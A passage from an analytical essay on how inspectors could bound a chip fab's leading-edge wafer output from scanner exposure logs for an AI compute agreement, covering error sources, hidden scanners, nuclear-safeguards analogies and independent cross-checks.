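| DRAM | 5 | 10 |
| 28 nm logic | 0 | 12 |

Even when there are as many equations as products, small input errors can cause larger errors in the estimated outputs. Suppose a fab makes 30,000 wafers at 3 nm, 20,000 at 5 nm and nothing else, and logs 880,000 EUV passes and 1,350,000 immersion passes. With the correct passes per wafer, solving the two equations gives both outputs exactly. If an analyst assumes that a 5 nm wafer takes 28 immersion passes instead of 30, the estimates become about 27,300 wafers at 3 nm and 23,800 at 5 nm. The 7 percent input error makes the 5 nm estimate 19 percent too high, but the total only about 2 percent too high.

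### The largest leading-edge output that fits

An inspector enforcing a cap needs to know the largest number of leading-edge wafers the exposure totals allow. A linear programme finds it by maximising a sum whose unknowns must satisfy a set of linear equations and can't be negative.

Suppose a site that could make all five products logs 1,000,000 EUV passes and 3,000,000 immersion passes:

*20 × (3 nm) + 14 × (5 nm) + 5 × (DRAM) = 1,000,000*

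*25 × (3 nm) + 30 × (5 nm) + 40 × (7 nm) + 10 × (DRAM) + 12 × (28 nm) = 3,000,000*

The sum to maximise is the number of 3 nm, 5 nm and 7 nm wafers. With only two equations, the problem is small enough to solve by hand:

1. Set the 28 nm wafers to zero, because the immersion passes they use could go to 7 nm wafers instead.
2. Compare products that use the same number of EUV passes. Fourteen 3 nm wafers, 20 5 nm wafers or 56 DRAM wafers all take 280. They take 350, 600 and 560 immersion passes, respectively.
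3. Replace the 20 5 nm wafers with 14 3 nm wafers. This loses six wafers but frees 250 immersion passes, enough for 6.25 wafers at 7 nm, so the total rises by a quarter of a wafer. Replacing the DRAM adds 14 leading-edge wafers and frees enough immersion passes for another 5.25.
4. Give all the EUV passes to 3 nm wafers. That makes 50,000 wafers, which use 1,250,000 immersion passes. The other 1,750,000 make 43,750 wafers at 7 nm.

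The maximum is 93,750 leading-edge wafers. The smallest and largest values always occur in mixes with no more products than equations, so with two equations it is enough to check pairs of products. Six pairs fit both totals:

| Mix that fits both totals | Leading-edge logic wafers |
|---|---|
| 50,000 at 3 nm and 43,750 at 7 nm | 93,750 |
| 71,430 at 5 nm and 21,430 at 7 nm | 92,860 |
| 71,430 at 5 nm and 71,430 at 28 nm | 71,430 |
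| 50,000 at 3 nm and 145,830 at 28 nm | 50,000 |
| 200,000 of DRAM and 25,000 at 7 nm | 25,000 |
| 200,000 of DRAM and 83,330 at 28 nm | 0 |

The two totals alone allow anything from zero to 93,750. Outside information can narrow this range. If inspectors confirm that the site has no memory line, the minimum rises to 50,000. If sales records also show that the site delivered at least 60,000 wafers at 28 nm, those wafers account for 720,000 immersion passes, and the maximum falls to 75,750.

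The wafer total also does not reflect differences in quality. The first two mixes in the table differ by only about 1 percent in wafers, but a 3 nm wafer and a 7 nm wafer do not provide the same computing power. A cap on computing power would need a weight for each product in the sum, which could change the best mix.

Commercial databases of fabs could supply outside knowledge, but they have a similar problem. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, the industry association SEMI lists one feature size per fab, often the finest the fab can make, which tends to overstate capacity at the finest node. A fab that SEMI records as 40 nm may also make 65, 90 and 130 nm chips. TechInsights instead gives a range of feature sizes with rough capacity shares. For China, however, the OECD thinks that actual capacity is probably higher than its data show.

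### Wafers that are still in the fab

Because wafers spend months in the fab, dividing a month's passes by the passes per wafer overstates output when production is growing.

Suppose each wafer takes four months to make, with its lithography passes spread evenly over that time, and a new fab steadily raises its wafer starts from zero to 40,000 a month over eight months. By then, it is finishing wafers it started four months earlier, when the rate was 20,000 a month. The scanners are exposing wafers started throughout those four months, when starts averaged 30,000 a month, so an estimate based on the exposure count would be 50 percent above current output. With steady growth like this, the estimate matches the fab's output half a production cycle later.

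The cumulative error is larger. Over the eight months, the scanners do enough work for about 93,000 complete wafers, but the fab finishes only 40,000. Another 120,000 are still in the building at various stages, and the passes they have already had are equivalent to 53,000 complete wafers. An inspector who knows how much unfinished work was in the fab at the start and end of the period can correct for it:

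*finished wafers = passes ÷ passes per wafer + work in progress at the start − work in progress at the end*

Work in progress is in equivalent wafers, so a wafer that has had half of its passes counts as 0.5.

When production falls, output estimates based on the log are too low. If a fab has been starting 10,000 wafers a month and then starts no more, it will finish 40,000 wafers over the next four months but log only 20,000 wafers' worth of passes. This matters for a treaty that limits production from a fixed date, because a fab could fill its line just before the limit begins.

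The problem is worse with EUV logs alone, because the upper wiring levels need only DUV scanners. A fab could stockpile wafers that have had their last EUV pass and complete them later without adding anything to the EUV log. Inspectors would need to count the unfinished wafers on the day the limit took effect.

### Wafers that move between buildings

One building's log can miss passes that a wafer received in another. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report that an enclosed bridge with an automated overhead track connects two SMIC fabs, which they consider "effectively one fab". One makes advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. The other is allowed to import equipment because it officially runs older processes.

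They suspect that the two buildings share wafers or machines, but they infer this from the bridge and the incentive to use it, and present no record of a 7 nm wafer crossing. They also describe a startup, Pengjin, that is building a cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, another company on the Entity List, so the arrangement may not be unique to SMIC.

Suppose scanners in building A log 1,200,000 immersion passes on 7 nm wafers that need 40 passes each. That implies 30,000 wafers. If each wafer actually received 30 of its passes in A and the other 10 in building B, the fab made 40,000 wafers, and the estimate is 10,000, or a quarter, too low. Building B's scanners would log the other 400,000 passes. Someone who assumed those passes were for 28 nm wafers, at 12 passes each, would also count about 33,000 older wafers that don't exist.

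Adding the two logs before dividing fixes this, since 1,600,000 passes at 40 per wafer make 40,000 wafers. An inspector should therefore treat connected or neighbouring buildings as one fab. Patel and colleagues go further and argue that export controls should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

### Wiring on the back and silicon for packaging

Some passes print patterns outside the usual stack of layers on the front of a wafer. Intel's 18A process, for example, puts the wires that deliver power on the back. After printing the front, the fab bonds the wafer face down to another one, thins it and prints the power wiring on the exposed side. These passes add to the log but not to the number of wafers. If the back takes eight passes (an assumption) and the analyst divides the logged passes by 80, the count for the front alone, the wafer estimate is 10 percent too high.

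Interposers can cause a larger error. An interposer is a piece of silicon whose wiring connects the logic dies to the memory in an AI accelerator. Fabs print interposers on separate wafers from the dies. The wiring is coarse and takes only a few passes, but a large interposer fills several fields, and few fit on a wafer.

Making 100,000 accelerators with one large die each takes about 2,780 logic wafers at 36 good dies per wafer, the figure calculated earlier for TSMC. Those wafers need about 208,000 passes at 75 per wafer. If each interposer covers 2,500 mm², about 15 fit on a wafer, so the accelerators also need roughly 6,670 interposer wafers. These add 67,000 passes, assuming 10 passes per wafer. Treating all the passes as logic would overestimate the number of logic wafers by about a third.

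This error occurs only if the log includes the interposer line, which chipmakers often put in a separate packaging plant. It doesn't affect EUV counts, because interposer wiring is too coarse to need EUV.

### Scanners missing from the log

If some scanners are missing from the log, the count is a lower bound on output. But a complete log from one type of scanner is enough to set an upper limit, as long as each wafer needs a known minimum number of passes on that type. For 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, a complete EUV log would work even if the fab hid some of its DUV scanners. For 7 nm wafers made without EUV, inspectors would need a complete immersion log.

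That would be difficult in China, which has a large fleet of immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are versions of the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980i. The total is plausible, according to the article, but ASML's accounts don't confirm the yearly purchases. The Centre's estimate of about 90 for 2024 matches AEI's, though the two may not be independent. Nobody outside China seems to know how many of the scanners are running.

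If eight immersion scanners were missing, about 2 percent of the 343, they could make 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm while working at half of AEI's theoretical speed. That is the upper end of what Nikkei reported for all of China's relatively advanced production. A hidden line would also need the rest of a fab's equipment, which makes it harder to build and easier to find than a scanner alone.

Outsiders can lose track of a scanner in several ways. Patel and colleagues note that a company can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. Used NXT:1980Di machines are also readily available, according to Tom's Hardware, so ASML's shipping records may not show where a machine is now. Maintenance visits give some information because, according to AEI, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. AEI recommends ending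 this service for scanners that can make near-frontier chips. That would slow China's production but also remove one of the few outside sources of information about the fleet.

Missing counts from dry scanners are a smaller gap. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese scanner maker, says that several of its dry machines work on domestic production lines for logic and memory. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports the company's claim that they have supported a cumulative output of more than 10 million wafers, though this figure probably counts passes, as ASML's totals do. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes a much smaller role, with fabs using SMEE's machines mostly for packaging. If a log left out 10 dry passes from an 80-pass wafer, dividing by 80 would give an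 estimate 12.5 percent too low. Dividing immersion passes by 40, the number per wafer, would avoid the problem.

### Chinese-made immersion scanners

An inspector who relies on ASML's records would also miss scanners made in China. In July 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion scanners (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The report names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the startup whose prototype SMIC has been testing. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

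DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines by the end of July, while The Straits Times describes deliveries as still to come, with further testing needed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the first machines are for validating production lines, not for volume output. The machines print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reportedly reach 7 nm with multiple patterning, but no one has published their speed or overlay.

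The capacity of these machines can only be guessed. If they expose 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML claims for its best immersion scanners, and run two-thirds of the time, five of them make 4.8 million passes a year, enough for 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or 33,000 at 28 nm. Machines under test will run much less. If they run 20 percent of the time, five could support about 3,000 wafers a month at 7 nm.

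The machines could add to 7 nm capacity even if they can't print a 7 nm layer well. A fab that uses them for 28 nm wafers frees the same number of passes on its ASML scanners for 7 nm work. This would raise 7 nm output only if scanners were the bottleneck, and China already seems to have far more scanners than its 7 nm production needs. Five more machines add about 1.5 percent to a fleet of 343, and the 20 planned for 2027 would bring the increase to about 7 percent.

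It is unclear whether Aishengna can make that many. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts come from Japan and that supply delays have held 2026 output to around five machines. TrendForce reports that Yuliangsheng's scanners use lenses from the German optics company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources suggested the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If so, the supply of used lenses could also limit production.

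Forecasts of when Chinese scanners will matter differ partly because they cover different milestones. UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project forecast a later step, the use of 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale commercial chip production, and its estimates cluster around 2035. One of its methods treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equivalent to an ASML machine from 2007. Adding the 8 to 11 years that ASML and its customers then took to reach 7 nm gives 2033 to 2036.

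That forecast relies on the history of a single company, and China can copy a design that ASML had to invent. The forecast acknowledges this and also lists reasons for a later date, such as less experienced suppliers. The July reports don't contradict it, because five machines under test are not large-scale production. But a few scanners could matter to an inspector much sooner. If each can make nearly a million passes a year, omitting one from the log could hide about 24,000 wafers a year at 7 nm.

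## How tightly could an exposure log bound a fab's leading-edge output?

If every scanner in a fab is on the inspector's list, and the logs are complete and have not been falsified, a total exposure count bounds the fab's output to within about 15 percent. A count for each layer reduces the margin to 2 or 3 percent. At a large fab, 2 percent of a month's output is still enough for tens of thousands of AI chips.

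Suppose a fab declares that it finished 50,000 wafers at 3 nm last month, with 20 EUV passes each. Those wafers need 1,000,000 passes, but the log, which is accurate, shows 1,060,000. Production has been steady, so work in progress doesn't explain the difference. The inspector has to decide whether the extra 60,000 passes came from ordinary waste or from wafers the fab didn't declare.

### A single total

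If outside estimates of the passes per wafer could be off by two in either direction, the logged total alone implies between 48,200 wafers (at 22 passes each) and 58,900 (at 18).

Neither figure allows for waste. The table corrects for test wafers and rework at the rates assumed earlier for a mature fab, with test wafers taking 3 to 8 percent of all passes and rework taking 1 to 5 percent of product passes. The table also includes an assumed scrap rate of 2 percent of wafers, lost on average halfway through.

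| True EUV passes per wafer | Wafers before correction | Finished wafers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58,900 | 51,100 to 56,000 |
| 20 | 53,000 | 46,000 to 50,400 |
| 22 | 48,200 | 41,800 to 45,800 |

At 20 passes per wafer, the declaration of 50,000 is believable only if the fab wastes little. At 18, even the most wasteful fab in the range finished over 1,000 wafers more than it declared. At 22, the fab can't have finished as many as it declared. The same declaration and log can therefore indicate honesty, hidden production or exaggeration, depending on the number of passes per wafer, which the fab knows and the inspector doesn't.

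### Totals for each type of scanner

A second total, for immersion scanners, helps show what the fab was making. At the 25 immersion passes per 3 nm wafer assumed earlier, the declared wafers need 1,250,000 passes. Suppose the immersion log shows 1,325,000, also 6 percent too many.

The log contains 1.25 immersion passes for every EUV pass, which is the ratio for 3 nm. Any other product in the mix would raise the ratio, since it is about 2.1 at 5 nm and 2 for DRAM, and 7 nm and 28 nm wafers made without EUV add only immersion passes. From the EUV total alone, the fab could have made 75,700 wafers at 5 nm or 212,000 wafers of DRAM instead, but the ratio rules this out. Waste hardly affects the ratio as long as both types of scanner waste a similar share of their passes.

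The conclusion depends on the assumption that a 3 nm wafer takes 25 immersion passes. If it takes 23, then 53,000 wafers use 1,219,000 passes, and the remaining 106,000 are enough for 2,650 wafers at 7 nm.

The second total also doesn't correct an error in the assumed number of passes per wafer. A wafer with 16 EUV passes and 20 immersion passes has the same ratio as one with 20 and 25, but the same log would represent a quarter more wafers at the lower pass counts.

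### A count for each layer

When the log records which mask the scanner used, the inspector can add up the passes for each layer. If the fab prints a layer once on every wafer, the count for that layer is the number of wafers that reached it, plus repeats and any test or development wafers. The inspector doesn't need to know how many passes a wafer needs in total. For a layer that takes two masks, either mask's count works.

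Every finished wafer has passed through every layer, so with steady production, the number of finished wafers can't exceed the lowest wafer count recorded at any layer. A 3 nm wafer takes about 70 masks, so an inspector who also has the DUV logs can compare about 70 counts of the same wafers. The comparison should include only layers that all the fab's designs share, because a design with fewer metal levels skips some of the upper ones.

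The pattern across layers also helps explain the surplus. The table shows three ways the same 60,000 extra EUV passes could arise.

| Cause of the 60,000 extra passes | First EUV layer of declared designs | Last EUV layer of declared designs | Passes with other masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste (35,000 on test wafers, 15,000 repeats, 10,000 on wafers the fab later scrapped) | 51,750 | 50,750 | 35,000 |
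| 3,000 undeclared wafers of a declared design | 53,000 | 53,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 undeclared wafers of a secret design | 50,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |

Waste leaves a slope, because wafers that the fab scraps along the way appear in the early layers and not in the late ones. Undeclared wafers of a declared design raise every layer by the same amount. (The last two rows leave out waste entirely to keep the patterns clear. A real fab would show a mixture.)

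A secret design is harder to notice because all its passes use masks that belong to no declared product, as test exposures do. But it would need 20 such masks with about 3,000 passes each, and the same wafers would return to be exposed with one mask after another, unlike the wafers for focus checks. The inspector should therefore add up the passes from all the masks that print a given layer, whichever product the fab assigns them to.

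In the first row, the lowest count is 50,750, so the fab can't have hidden more than 750 wafers. To estimate output, the inspector has to subtract repeats and development wafers on that layer. If repeats are 1 to 5 percent and development wafers account for up to 2 percent of the layer's passes (an assumption), the fab finished between 47,400 and 50,200 wafers. If the log also identifies each wafer, only the number of development wafers remains uncertain.

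### The error budget

The next table shows half the width of each input's plausible range, as a percentage of the estimate. The combined rows use the square root of the sum of the squares, the usual way to add independent errors. The last column assumes that the fab shares its die layout and test results, and that these leave the yield uncertain by 2 percent.

| Source of error | Total passes only | Counts by layer | Counts by layer and yield data |
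|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per wafer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-product wafers | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrapped wafers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Finished wafers, combined** | **10.5** | **2.2** | **2.2** |
| Dies per wafer, 814 mm² | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Die yield, 814 mm² (32 to 57 percent) | 28 | 28 | 2 |
| **Working dies, combined** | **30** | **28** | **3** |

Better logs make the wafer count almost five times as precise, but the estimate of working AI chips hardly improves until the fab shares its yield. An agreement that limits wafers could rely on layer counts, but one that limits chips would also need yield data or a count of chips after packaging.

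The combined rows understate the error if the fab is trying to cheat, because they assume independent errors, which partly cancel. A fab hiding wafers would push every number it reported in the same direction, so the errors would add up, to about 15 percent with totals and 3 percent with layer counts.

It also matters whether an error changes from month to month. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, calls an error random if it varies between measurements of the same quantity, and systematic if it stays constant over a series of them. Repeating the measurement reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

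Suppose the monthly wafer estimate has a random error of 2 percent, or 1,000 wafers. Over a year, high and low months partly cancel, and the error grows to about 3,500 wafers, or 0.6 percent of the 600,000 the fab makes. A systematic error of the same size doesn't cancel, so it grows to 12,000 wafers, which is still 2 percent.

Most of the large errors in this audit are systematic. If the inspector assumes 20 passes and the truth is 18, the estimate is wrong in the same way every month until the fab changes its process. Errors in the average repeat rate and the defect density persist in the same way. Random error is small. With 63 dies on each of 50,000 wafers and a 57 percent yield, chance changes the number of good dies by about 900 in 1.8 million if defects land independently, and by somewhat more if they cluster.

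Errors from work in progress don't build up. If unfinished work grows by 2,000 wafers' worth in a month, that month's estimate is 4 percent too high, but if it grows by the same total over a year, the annual estimate is only 0.3 percent too high.

### What the 60,000 passes could be

At mid-range waste rates for a mature fab, finishing 50,000 wafers would take about 1,085,000 EUV passes. The log contains 25,000 fewer, so the surplus of 60,000 is a little smaller than an inspector should expect.

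The allowance for waste is wide, though. The declared wafers would need 52,000 extra passes at the lowest rates in the range and 153,000 at the highest. If this fab is as efficient as the lowest rates imply, about 8,000 of its passes are unexplained, which is enough for 390 undeclared wafers, or 14,000 large AI dies at 36 good dies per wafer.

In the extreme case where the fab wasted nothing and all 60,000 passes went into undeclared production, it made 3,000 extra wafers. At 36 good dies each, that is 108,000 H100-size dies. If the yield were as low as estimated for SMIC's 7 nm process, giving 20 good dies per wafer, the total would be 60,000. A 3 nm die of that size would also outperform the H100's, which is made on an older process. If the fab made phone processors instead, the same wafers would hold about 1.8 million of them, but these would not matter for an AI agreement.

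Whether 108,000 dies is a lot depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of computing power as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might work together on a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. At one die per accelerator, the 3,000 wafers would supply more than 20 sites of that size. If each accelerator took two dies and 80 percent survived packaging, they would still supply eight.

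The fab needs about 139 wafers and 2,780 EUV passes to make the 5,000 single-die chips that fill one site. Those passes are 0.26 percent of the month's log, about a tenth of the layer-count method's 2.2 percent error.

A fab could deliberately hide production in the waste allowance. If its true waste were at the bottom of the range and the inspector accepted anything up to the top, it could run 101,000 extra passes a month and attribute them to rework and testing. Those passes would make about 4,800 wafers, or 173,000 large dies, which is almost 10 percent of the fab's declared output.

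A fab would hide even more wafers by overstating the number of passes per wafer. If it removes two EUV masks from its process but keeps declaring 20 passes, and its waste is again at the low end, the passes logged in this audit would be enough for about 56,000 wafers, 6,000 more than it declared. An inspector couldn't detect this from the total, because an efficient fab with a 20-pass process would also log 1,060,000 passes. This could happen without any planning, since chipmakers remove masks as a process matures. An inspector can catch the discrepancy by comparing the declared process with the masks in the scanners' logs.

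### How nuclear inspectors handle a gap

The IAEA faces a similar problem in plants that handle plutonium as a solution or powder. Inspectors divide the plant into areas and draw up a balance for each one:

*material unaccounted for = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory*

In such plants the balance is almost never exactly zero, because every measured weight and concentration has some error. Inspectors therefore estimate the balance's standard deviation, σ, from those errors. They treat a gap of less than two or three σ as measurement error and a larger one as a reason to investigate.

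The same test works on a fab if the gap is defined as the wafer count implied by the log minus the declared count. With a total count, the midpoint estimate is 48,900 wafers, so the gap is about −1,100. If the 10.5 percent margin in the error budget represents two σ, one σ is about 2,600 wafers. The gap is well within the limit, so the fab passes.

However, passing the test means little if it can't detect the cheating that matters. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

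*smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput*

The 3.29 comes from allowing a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real loss. Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 σ, so an honest plant sets it off 5 percent of the time. A real loss has to be 1.645 σ above that threshold, or 3.29 σ in total, to set it off 95 percent of the time.

Applied to the audit, the formula gives:

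| Log | One σ, wafers a month | Smallest detectable surplus, wafers a month | The same in large AI dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total passes only | 2,600 | 8,700 | 312,000 |
| Counts by layer | 560 | 1,800 | 66,000 |

An inspector would almost certainly detect 3,000 undeclared wafers from exposure counts for each layer, but would probably miss them with only a total count. To detect the 139 wafers needed to supply a 5,000-chip site, the inspector would need an estimate with a standard deviation of about 42 wafers, or less than 0.1 percent of the month's output.

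A lower threshold means more false alarms. At a 5 percent rate, monthly tests of 20 honest fabs would raise about 12 false alarms a year. According to the IAEA, inspectors generally choose a rate of about 1 percent to limit the number of investigations. For the layer counts, this would raise the smallest detectable surplus from 1,800 to about 2,200 wafers. Lyman thinks the nuclear rules should allow more false alarms, as travellers accept at airports. That argument is stronger for plutonium than for chips, since a false alarm at a fab could expose a chipmaker's trade secrets, and the tests would guard against something less dangerous than a stolen bomb.

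### Known limits of nuclear accounting

At a large plutonium plant, even a small percentage error in measurement can hide a significant loss. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, meaning that someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive from it. Lyman cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. With a 1 percent error and one inventory a year, a loss there would have to reach 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95 percent sure that it wasn't measurement error.

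According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), that 1 percent figure dates from the 1970s, and nobody has revised it since.

Small gaps can also build up. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a Japanese group that campaigns on nuclear issues, points out that a plant's unaccounted-for plutonium can be below one significant quantity every year and still exceed it over several years. The same would happen at a fab if the error in the layer-count method is systematic. The smallest detectable surplus would grow from 1,800 wafers in a month to about 22,000 in a year, or almost 800,000 large dies.

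A cheat can exploit this without falsifying anything. The IAEA describes a method in which the operator removes material, reduces the recorded inventory to match and relies on measurement error to cover the gap. It also warns that an operator can adjust unverified entries, such as waste and discards, to produce any balance it likes. At a fab, the entries to watch would be rework, test wafers and scrap.

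Inspectors can check such entries by sampling. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is:

*sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

N is the number of items, D the number of false ones, and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose the fab has labelled 3,000 wafers as test wafers, but 139 of them are really products. An inspector who checks 64 of the 3,000 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 139, provided that product wafers are recognisable. Checking 64 wafers from the whole month's production would be nearly useless, so the labels are useful even if some are false.

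Gaps in nuclear accounting have also been slow to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the plant couldn't account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Its instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 percent, so inspectors couldn't rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator took more than two years and spent $100 million to get the unexplained amount below 10 kg.

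In 2003, Japan admitted that its Tokai reprocessing plant had a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium, almost 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. It later attributed 147 kg to radioactive decay, liquid waste and the cladding of the fuel. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely. Inspectors would have the same reason to doubt a fab that attributed its surplus exposure passes to unmeasured amounts of rework and testing.

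Counting more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect, because less material passes through between counts. Miller calculated that weekly inventories would reveal the abrupt loss of a single significant quantity at a large plant, but each inventory takes about a week. A fab could count weekly much more easily, since it already tracks product wafers automatically. With weekly layer counts, the smallest surplus detectable in one week would be about 430 wafers, or 15,000 large dies. But weekly counts don't help against a fab that hides a steady 1 percent, because an allowance that is 1 percent too generous would cover it every week.

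Frequent data are also useless if nobody acts on them. In 2005, the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain discovered a leak of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Four years earlier, the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had said that the plant's near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The leak began beside a tank used to measure incoming material, and the accounting staff took eight months to notice anything wrong.

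### Where the comparison fails

Wafers can be counted individually, whereas plutonium solution has to be measured in bulk. The IAEA likewise distinguishes plants that handle loose material from those that handle sealed items, such as fuel assemblies. For items, it expects the unaccounted-for amount to be zero and investigates any other result. Since fabs mark each product wafer with a permanent ID, an inspector could also demand that every wafer that entered the line be accounted for as finished, scrapped or still in progress. Hiding production would then mean keeping wafers out of the tracking system, and the scanners would log passes on wafers with no history.

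Exposures also differ from plutonium because they aren't a material, so an inspector can't compare the amount that entered the fab with the amount that left. The inspector has to infer production from the activity recorded in the log. The closer nuclear parallel is a monitor that the IAEA uses mainly at research reactors. It measures the coolant's temperature and flow to calculate how much power the reactor produced, which helps inspectors judge whether it could have made undeclared plutonium. The IAEA treats undeclared production at a known plant as a separate problem from the theft of declared material, and the violation in the fab audit would be undeclared production.

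Chips also have no agreed threshold like the 8 kg one, which rests on the unchanging physics of bombs. The example's figure of 5,000 chips rests on a rough guess about training methods, and it will keep changing as chips improve and developers learn to train models across many sites.

Fabs give inspectors more time than nuclear facilities do. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium compounds into bomb parts in one to three weeks. A wafer spends months in the fab, and its chips must then be packaged with memory. They add no computing power until someone installs them in a data centre. An inspector who finds a surplus may therefore still be able to look for the chips five months later.

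Inspectors would also start with much less experience. The IAEA bases its current error estimates on more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which the operator and the inspector each measured the same item. Nobody has similar data on rework rates or test wafers at leading-edge fabs. Inspectors could begin to collect such data by counting wafers into a scanner for a few days and comparing their count with the log.

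Undeclared sites are a problem for both fab inspectors and nuclear inspectors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, early nuclear inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

### Independent records

Records from outside the scanners can reduce the remaining error, especially if another company keeps them. The records below count different things, so each helps with a different part of the error budget. The quantities are illustrative.

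**Blank wafers.** A fab with 2 percent scrap has to start about 51,000 wafers to finish 50,000. If it also buys five to nine new test wafers for every 100 product wafers, it needs 53,600 to 55,600 blanks a month. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of passes per wafer, the largest source of error in the total count. A fab that hid 6,000 wafers by declaring 20 passes instead of 18 would have to buy over 6,000 more blanks than its declaration implies. That is too many to explain as test wafers, but hiding 139 wafers would go unnoticed.

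Blank wafer purchases can be a misleading measure of output when the fab builds up a stock or reuses test wafers, so the inspector would also need to count the blanks in storage. Processes with power wiring on the back bond each product wafer to a second wafer, which can double the number of blanks used.

Every pass needs a fresh coat of resist, and EUV resists differ from those for immersion scanners, so purchases of EUV resist should track the total number of EUV passes. If each coat takes 1 ml, the audit's log implies 1,060 litres a month. The 60,000 surplus passes account for only 60 litres, which could easily be lost in cleaning and spillage. Resist records are therefore better for detecting a scanner that is missing from the log than for explaining a surplus.

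**Light-source pulses.** An EUV source fires about 50,000 short pulses of light a second. By the earlier estimate, a pass at the rated dose needs about 5 seconds of light, or roughly 260,000 pulses. An inspector could use a pulse counter to check whether the log is complete, but only if the log records the dose. The inspector would also have to subtract pulses fired during calibration. The counter isn't fully independent of the log, because ASML makes both the source and the scanner.

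**Electricity and water.** A model like imec's could estimate how much electricity and water a wafer should use. Electricity is a weak check on output. Gallagher reports that in the model, 40 to 50 percent of a fab's electricity goes to things other than the process machines. If that part doesn't change with output, 6 percent more wafers would raise electricity use by only 3 to 4 percent. Consumption per wafer also changes as engineers improve the process. In her example of a 28 nm fab that makes about a million wafers a year, better recipes for a tenth of the wet-cleaning steps would save about 6 kWh and 40 litres of water per wafer.

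**Packaged chips.** Packaged chips set a minimum on output, while blank wafers and layer counts set a maximum, because the fab must have made at least as many good dies as the packaging plants used. Suppose the audited fab makes only large AI dies, and the plants report using 1,850,000 of them in a typical month. At 36 good dies per wafer, the fab made at least about 51,400 wafers, more than it declared. This test needs an accurate yield and assumes that the dies came from that month's production, not from storage. It would also miss dies sent to a secret packaging plant. Sales of high-bandwidth memory might reveal those, since each accelerator needs several stacks.

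The inspector can average two independent records, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the blank-wafer estimate has a σ of 2 percent. Combining it with the total pass count reduces σ from 5.3 to 1.9 percent, and the smallest detectable surplus from 8,700 wafers a month to about 3,100. Combining it with the layer counts reduces σ only from 1.1 to 1.0 percent. If a fab refuses to disclose its layers, its wafer suppliers' sales records are the next best source.
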